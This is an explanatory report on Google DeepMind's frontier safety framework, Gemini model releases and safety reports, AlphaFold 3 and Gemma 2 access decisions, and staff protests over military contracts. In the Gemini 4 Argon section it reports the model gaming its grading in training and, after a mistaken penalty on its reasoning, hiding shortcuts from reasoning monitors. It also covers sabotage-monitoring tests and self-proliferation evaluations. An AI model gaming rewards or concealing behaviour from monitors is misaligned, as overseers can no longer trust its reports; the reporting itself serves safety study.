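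Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for all the misuse CCLs from RAND's level 2 to a new "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. For machine-learning research, it recommended level 3 if a model has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 if it can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost. For cyberattacks, Google acknowledged that well-resourced states might want to steal a capable model, but still recommended only level 2+, arguing that society could adapt and automate its defences and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

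A staff member at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the TCLs and the stronger security in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but thought the new governance section lacked detail. The section mentions escalation procedures without saying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also asked when outside experts would be involved and what information they would get, and pointed out that the definitions of the CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe".

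Two of the 2024 criticisms still applied after all three revisions. The first was the lack of firm commitments. In version 3.1 Google "aims" to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it may depart from its recommended security levels if it judges that other protection is adequate, for example because it matches the security that other companies give similar models. Similarly, when deciding whether to release a model, Google may count it in the model's favour that a rival's equally capable model is already public with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, because a second source of the same help adds less danger than the first. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google answers that many of these safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry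 adopts them.

The second was the difficulty of knowing when tests would happen. Version 1.0 gave target intervals for testing, but version 3.1 gives none, so outsiders can't check Google's conduct against a schedule. Google instead assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they are meaningfully more capable. This covers updates to released models more clearly than the 2024 text did. "Alert thresholds" are supposed to give warning if a model might reach a CCL before the next assessment. The first CCL for machine-learning research has also become less useful as a warning, because a model reaches it only after it "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially.

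### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model and the model's limits. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model had been through "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published a card, and Fortune described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at Seoul.

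The model card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the model. An AI governance expert called it "meager" in Fortune, which noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. The May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that Google publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models become generally available. The March release was labeled experimental, but this made little difference to users, who could already use the model's full capabilities.

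The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, received access only after the release. On 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians published a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. (Fortune's August article on the letter dates the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place that May.)

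Both positions have some support in the text. Undertaking I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, and Google said that it had. Under the same undertaking, companies should consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". It mentions testing by a company's home government, defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google this is the United States government, even though its AI laboratory is in London. Undertaking VIII requires companies only to explain what role outsiders play. On a narrow reading, Google therefore broke no explicit promise by giving a British institute late access.

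Google's case is weaker on transparency. The companies had committed to reporting their models' capabilities and limitations publicly. The text gives no deadline, but a report that arrives weeks after the public has the model comes too late to help people decide whether to use it. The delay also meant that nobody could check Google's claim about its pre-release tests when it mattered most. Gemini 2.5 Pro later turned out to be the first of Google's models to reach an alert threshold for cyberattacks.

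Google has since published model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its published cards, gives 18 November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, the day the model came out. Google's launch announcement also listed the UK institute among the bodies given early access.

### The first alerts, 2025 and early 2026

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though Google concluded that neither had reached the CCL itself. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for CBRN. Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the CBRN CCL, but decided after further analysis that it had not.

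Gemini 3 Pro did not reach a CCL in any domain. In cybersecurity it again met the alert threshold, solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's first set. Google had also prepared a harder second set of 13, and the model solved none of these from start to finish. The first set had become almost too easy to tell strong models apart, so the judgement that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL had to rest largely on newer tests.

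For CBRN threats, Google combined multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming in which experts tried to extract more than they could find on the web. The model's answers were mostly accurate but lacked the detail that someone with few resources would need. Outside testers agreed, finding that the model might save a trained person time but was of little use to people with less training and sometimes hindered them. Google also drew on early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which measured whether language models help novices carry out real laboratory work. The trial is more direct evidence of the danger than any written test, although it used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

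Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold and the newer, more capable Gemini 3 Pro did not, partly because Google had changed the measure in between. Google had previously looked mainly at capability. Under version 3.0 it assessed the additional harm a model might be expected to cause in the world, an approach it described as better calibrated. That may well be right, since knowledge a criminal can't act on does little damage, but the change means the two results are not comparable. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

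The outside testers worked on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, though Google judged it materially the same as the final one. The report does not name the testers, and a complaint on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog was that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts when the model came out.

In February 2026 Google reported a further increase in cyber capability with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model reached the alert threshold but remained below the CCL, according to the passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

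### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Gemini 4 Argon raised a more serious concern than the earlier warnings. Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCLs for biological threats and cyberattacks, and released it on the basis of safety cases, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Failing to rule out that a model has reached a CCL is a weaker finding than confirming it, but Google treats the two alike in practice because its tests and its understanding of the threats are too uncertain for it to wait for proof.

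Version 3.1 requires such a model to have safeguards aimed at the dangerous capability, tests of how well they resist attack, and an internal review body's agreement, based on a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For Argon, the evidence included tests of whether the safeguards covered the relevant requests and how well they withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Version 1.0, published in 2024, had already provided for a release of this kind at its deployment level 2. Google's Seoul commitment also allows it, provided that the company itself assesses the risk as staying below its threshold, and nobody outside Google yet has the power to overrule that assessment.

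Google also released the model in stages, starting with a selected group of cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The same skill that makes a model dangerous when attackers use it is useful to defenders, and vetting lets Google remove the restrictions for defenders while keeping them for potential attackers. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October 2026, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

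The report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Argon was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. It also assessed the risk that humans might lose control of the model. On this risk, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) said that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading.

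They also described an accident that bears on one of the safeguards in version 3.1, the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the model was hiding more. Google cited this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning, and how well the monitoring works depends on how well Google avoids such mistakes.

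In May 2024 Dragan, King and Dafoe had considered such risks beyond the reach of existing models. Within 29 months, Google could no longer rule out that a model it was about to release to the public had reached two of the company's own critical thresholds. Google detected the change by using the framework, and it published a report of more than 90 pages on Argon, far more than it had published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the safety of the release now depended on whether the safeguards worked, rather than mainly on the models' limited abilities, as it had in 2024.

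Argon was Google's strongest public model for only a few weeks. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced its successor on 28 October as the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities, and Google made it generally available on 10 November. Cybersecurity is one of the two areas where Google had already been unable to rule out a CCL. As of 5 November, the date of the newest card listed, Google DeepMind's index of model cards had no entry for Carbon, but the general release was still five days away.

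## Who may use the technology: AlphaFold 3, Gemma 2 and military customers

Google could release Gemini 4 Argon in stages because the model runs on Google's own servers, where the company decides who gets which version. In May and June 2024, its access rules varied widely. It kept AlphaFold 3 on a website with a daily limit, let anyone download Gemma 2, and continued to sell DeepMind's technology to governments through Google Cloud, its business of renting out computing power and software. Outside scientists protested the limits on AlphaFold 3, and some DeepMind staff wanted stricter limits on military customers.

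### AlphaFold 3: a website without code

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape molecules take when they bind to one another. AlphaFold 2 had worked on proteins, and the new model added DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, a class that includes most drugs. The user enters the sequence of each protein or strand and a written formula for each small molecule. The model then works in two stages, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explained in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*.

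1. A network called the pairformer builds a table with an entry for every pair of parts, where a part is a building block of a protein or strand, or a single atom of a small molecule. Each entry is a list of numbers that describes how the two parts relate. The network refines the table in 48 successive blocks.
2. A diffusion module places the atoms. It starts from random positions and removes the randomness step by step, guided by the table, until a structure is left. In training it received real structures with the atoms displaced and learned to put them back. Small displacements taught it local chemistry, and large ones taught it the overall shape.

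Diffusion always produces sharp detail, so AlphaFold 3 can produce a plausible structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed structure. The team reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data, because that model represents such stretches as long, loose loops.

On a benchmark of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed Vina, a standard program for the task, even though only Vina used information from the solved structures. Other results were weaker. For chains of sugars attached to proteins, 42.1 per cent of predictions came within the paper's limit of two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre). In the small-molecule benchmark, 4.4 per cent of predictions broke the rules of chirality, which distinguish a molecule from its mirror image.

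*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May without the code. Researchers could use a free server for non-commercial work, with ten predictions a day and a restricted list of small molecules. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in a letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that outside researchers could not test one of the paper's central claims, the model's performance on new drug-like molecules. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

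The paper's antibody results show how much the daily limit mattered. Abramson and colleagues ran the model from 1,000 random starting points and kept the prediction with the highest confidence score, and accuracy was still rising at 1,000. If each prediction on the server counts as one run, an outsider would have needed 100 days to repeat this for a single antibody.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code after weighing many factors, including biosecurity. It then asks for an alternative such as pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps. Wankowicz and colleagues thought turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months.

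More than 1,000 people eventually signed the letter. After it passed 500 signatures, the AlphaFold 3 team promised on X to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024, days before the deadline, but with restrictions. Anyone could download the model's code for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply to Google for the weights. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) recorded the release of the code in an *Addendum* in *Nature* later that month. The server's daily limit also rose, reaching 30 predictions per user by the time *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* was published.

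Google had a commercial reason not to release AlphaFold 3 openly, since doing so would have helped competitors of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Isomorphic staff wrote the paper with DeepMind, and Hassabis runs both companies. Biosecurity is a weaker explanation. Skipper said that *Nature* considers it in general, but she didn't say it had decided this case. The release terms also distinguish academic from commercial users, though a drug company is no more likely than a university to build a weapon. Requiring people to apply for the weights may still deter some misuse.

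The restrictions could not keep the method exclusive for long, because the paper described it in detail. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a similar open model, in November 2024, about six months after the paper and close to the letter's estimate of how long the work would take. OpenFold3, from a consortium of academic and industrial groups, followed in 2025. Both models' licences allow commercial use.

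### Gemma 2: a release that cannot be undone

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google released the two larger models in late June 2024 and the smallest at the end of July. Its licence allows commercial use and modification but forbids a list of harmful uses.

The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024) described in *Gemma 2* how the two smaller models learned from a larger one, a method called distillation. In ordinary training, a model reads some text and predicts the next token, and only the token that actually follows counts as correct. Suppose the text is "she poured herself a cup of" and the next word is "tea". A larger "teacher" model might give "tea" a probability of 50 per cent and "coffee" 40 per cent. A student that learns from these probabilities finds out from one example that coffee would have been nearly as good. In mathematical terms, training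 minimises

$$-\sum_x P_T(x \mid c)\,\log P_S(x \mid c)$$

where c is the text so far, x runs over the possible next tokens, and P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In a trial with a model of 2 billion parameters, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7 with the same amount of training text.

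The team acknowledged the "inherent risk to an irreversible release". Once people have downloaded the weights, Google can't delete the copies, add a filter or see how people use them. The licence gives Google a legal claim against people who misuse the model, but only if it can find them. Users might also train away the model's refusals. Most of the safeguards in the Frontier Safety Framework depend on the developer protecting the weights from theft and controlling the product. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model, because a fault discovered later remains in the copies people have already downloaded.

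Google DeepMind tested Gemma 2 with the methods that Phuong and colleagues had published in March. The main results for the largest model were these:

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, easier public challenges | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 | 34 of 76 |
| Hacking, Google's own challenges | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Hacking, hardest challenges | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
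| Self-proliferation, complete tasks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation, intermediate steps | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 22 of 45 |

Self-proliferation is a model's ability to spread copies of itself, as in the framework's autonomy CCL. The team also rated Gemma 2's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as low. Gemma 2 was good at building rapport, and 80 per cent of the participants in one study felt a personal connection with it. It was much worse than humans at persuading people of false answers. These scores are from 2024 and have little bearing on what open models can do now. Even in 2024, the 27-billion-parameter model completed nearly as many of the self-proliferation steps as Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose weights Google did not release.

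The Gemma 2 report never mentions the Frontier Safety Framework, although Google published the framework six weeks before the first Gemma 2 models and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote its announcement, is one of the report's sponsors. Google broke no rule by leaving it out, because it aimed to have the framework fully in place only by early 2025. But readers can't tell from the scores how far each was from a critical capability level (CCL), and an open-weight release is the one kind where Google can't correct a misjudgement.

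The team argued instead that Gemma 2 would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models already existed. Google used similar reasoning two years later, when version 3.1 of the framework allowed it to take rivals' releases into account. For Gemma 2, the argument was stronger in August, when the report came out, than in June. In the report's ranking of chat models, Gemma 2 27B ranked above Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is more than twice its size, and the Llama 3.1 models that beat it were not released until July. But a chat ranking measures what users like, which is a poor guide to danger. Gemma 2's low hacking scores support the team's conclusion better than the comparison with other models does.

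### The staff letter of 16 May 2024

Google had also placed DeepMind's technology in the hands of military customers. Nearly 200 people at the laboratory, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed an internal letter against this, dated 16 May, which TIME reported that August. They did not name a particular military and wrote that the letter was not about any one conflict. But they linked to TIME's report from April that Google was supplying cloud computing and AI directly to Israel's defence ministry under Project Nimbus, a wider contract with the Israeli government. They asked DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

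- investigate claims that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud;
- end military users' access to DeepMind technology;
- create a governance body to keep military clients from using it in future.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped an independent ethics board would oversee how it was used, but the board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with company-wide AI Principles. The leaders also tried to win more autonomy, but failed in 2021, two years before DeepMind merged with Google Brain.

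In 2024 the AI Principles still ruled out weapons, and they ruled out technologies whose purpose violated international law and human rights. They also ruled out AI likely to cause overall harm, unless Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They did not rule out military customers, so a payroll system for an army would have complied with the Principles but broken the 2014 promise. The signatories argued that any involvement with militaries or weapons manufacturers went against the Principles, but the text does not go that far, and the 2014 promise is much better support for their position.

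A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company followed its AI Principles and that Nimbus was for Israeli ministries that used its commercial cloud and had agreed to its terms. The spokesperson said the work was not aimed at classified or military tasks connected with weapons or intelligence. One signatory called Google's statement "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's terms legally bound its customers. Her pledge covered DeepMind's own work, but the signatories were mainly asking about customers' use of its technology. Several Google workers had told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little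 of how governments used its systems, so it might not be able to tell whether a customer was breaking the terms. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon agreement

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google then abandoned. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that employees felt they had lost bargaining power since then because of layoffs and cost-cutting.

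In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". On 1 May the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In 2024 Google had defended Nimbus by saying the work was neither classified nor military, a defence it could not use for the Pentagon agreement. Critics feared that the agreement would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans with few enforceable limits. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against it.

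Google's spokeswoman Jenn Crider told the New York Times that the company was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI and cloud companies. She said it remained committed to a consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That consensus is weaker than the deleted pledge because it does not specify who decides what oversight is appropriate or whether Google could stop a customer who disagreed.

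Union members at DeepMind pointed to Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In ZNetwork's *ai workers against the war machine*, they saw "no reason why Google cannot extend the same assurances to us". Google had at least a commercial reason not to. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic challenged in court.

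### The union campaign

On 5 May 2026 DeepMind workers in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, as Alliance News reported in *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They also wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The CWU reported 98 per cent support for the bid, but only its own members at DeepMind had voted, so the figure is weak evidence of support among other staff.

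Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not settle the matter. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electrical grids, resigned over the company's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. In her farewell letter, quoted in Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

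Liguori also made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that bars researchers from disparaging the company for life. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration with such restrictions. On 4 June 2024, current and former AI company employees, including Neel Nanda of DeepMind and his former colleague Ramana Kumar, had already used the "right to warn" letter to ask AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), DeepMind is now looking to amend the non-disparagement clause retroactively.

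On 12 November 2026 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a Wired report, put the number of eligible staff at roughly 1,000; Steinhorn gives 1,200. John Chadfield of the CWU accused management of treating the earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind's spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

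Even a clear victory in the ballot might not give the unions a say over military contracts. DeepMind argues that they could bargain only over matters like hours and holiday. British law largely supports this, because the statutory procedure covers only pay, hours and holiday unless the two sides agree to add more. Steinhorn, whose article is sympathetic to the union, thinks the workers' real strength is that they are hard to replace. Liguori told her that AI companies could not withstand a strike, but did not think one was close. On 1 December Steinhorn expected the vote "soon", and the organisers hoped that more than half of the eligible staff would take part.
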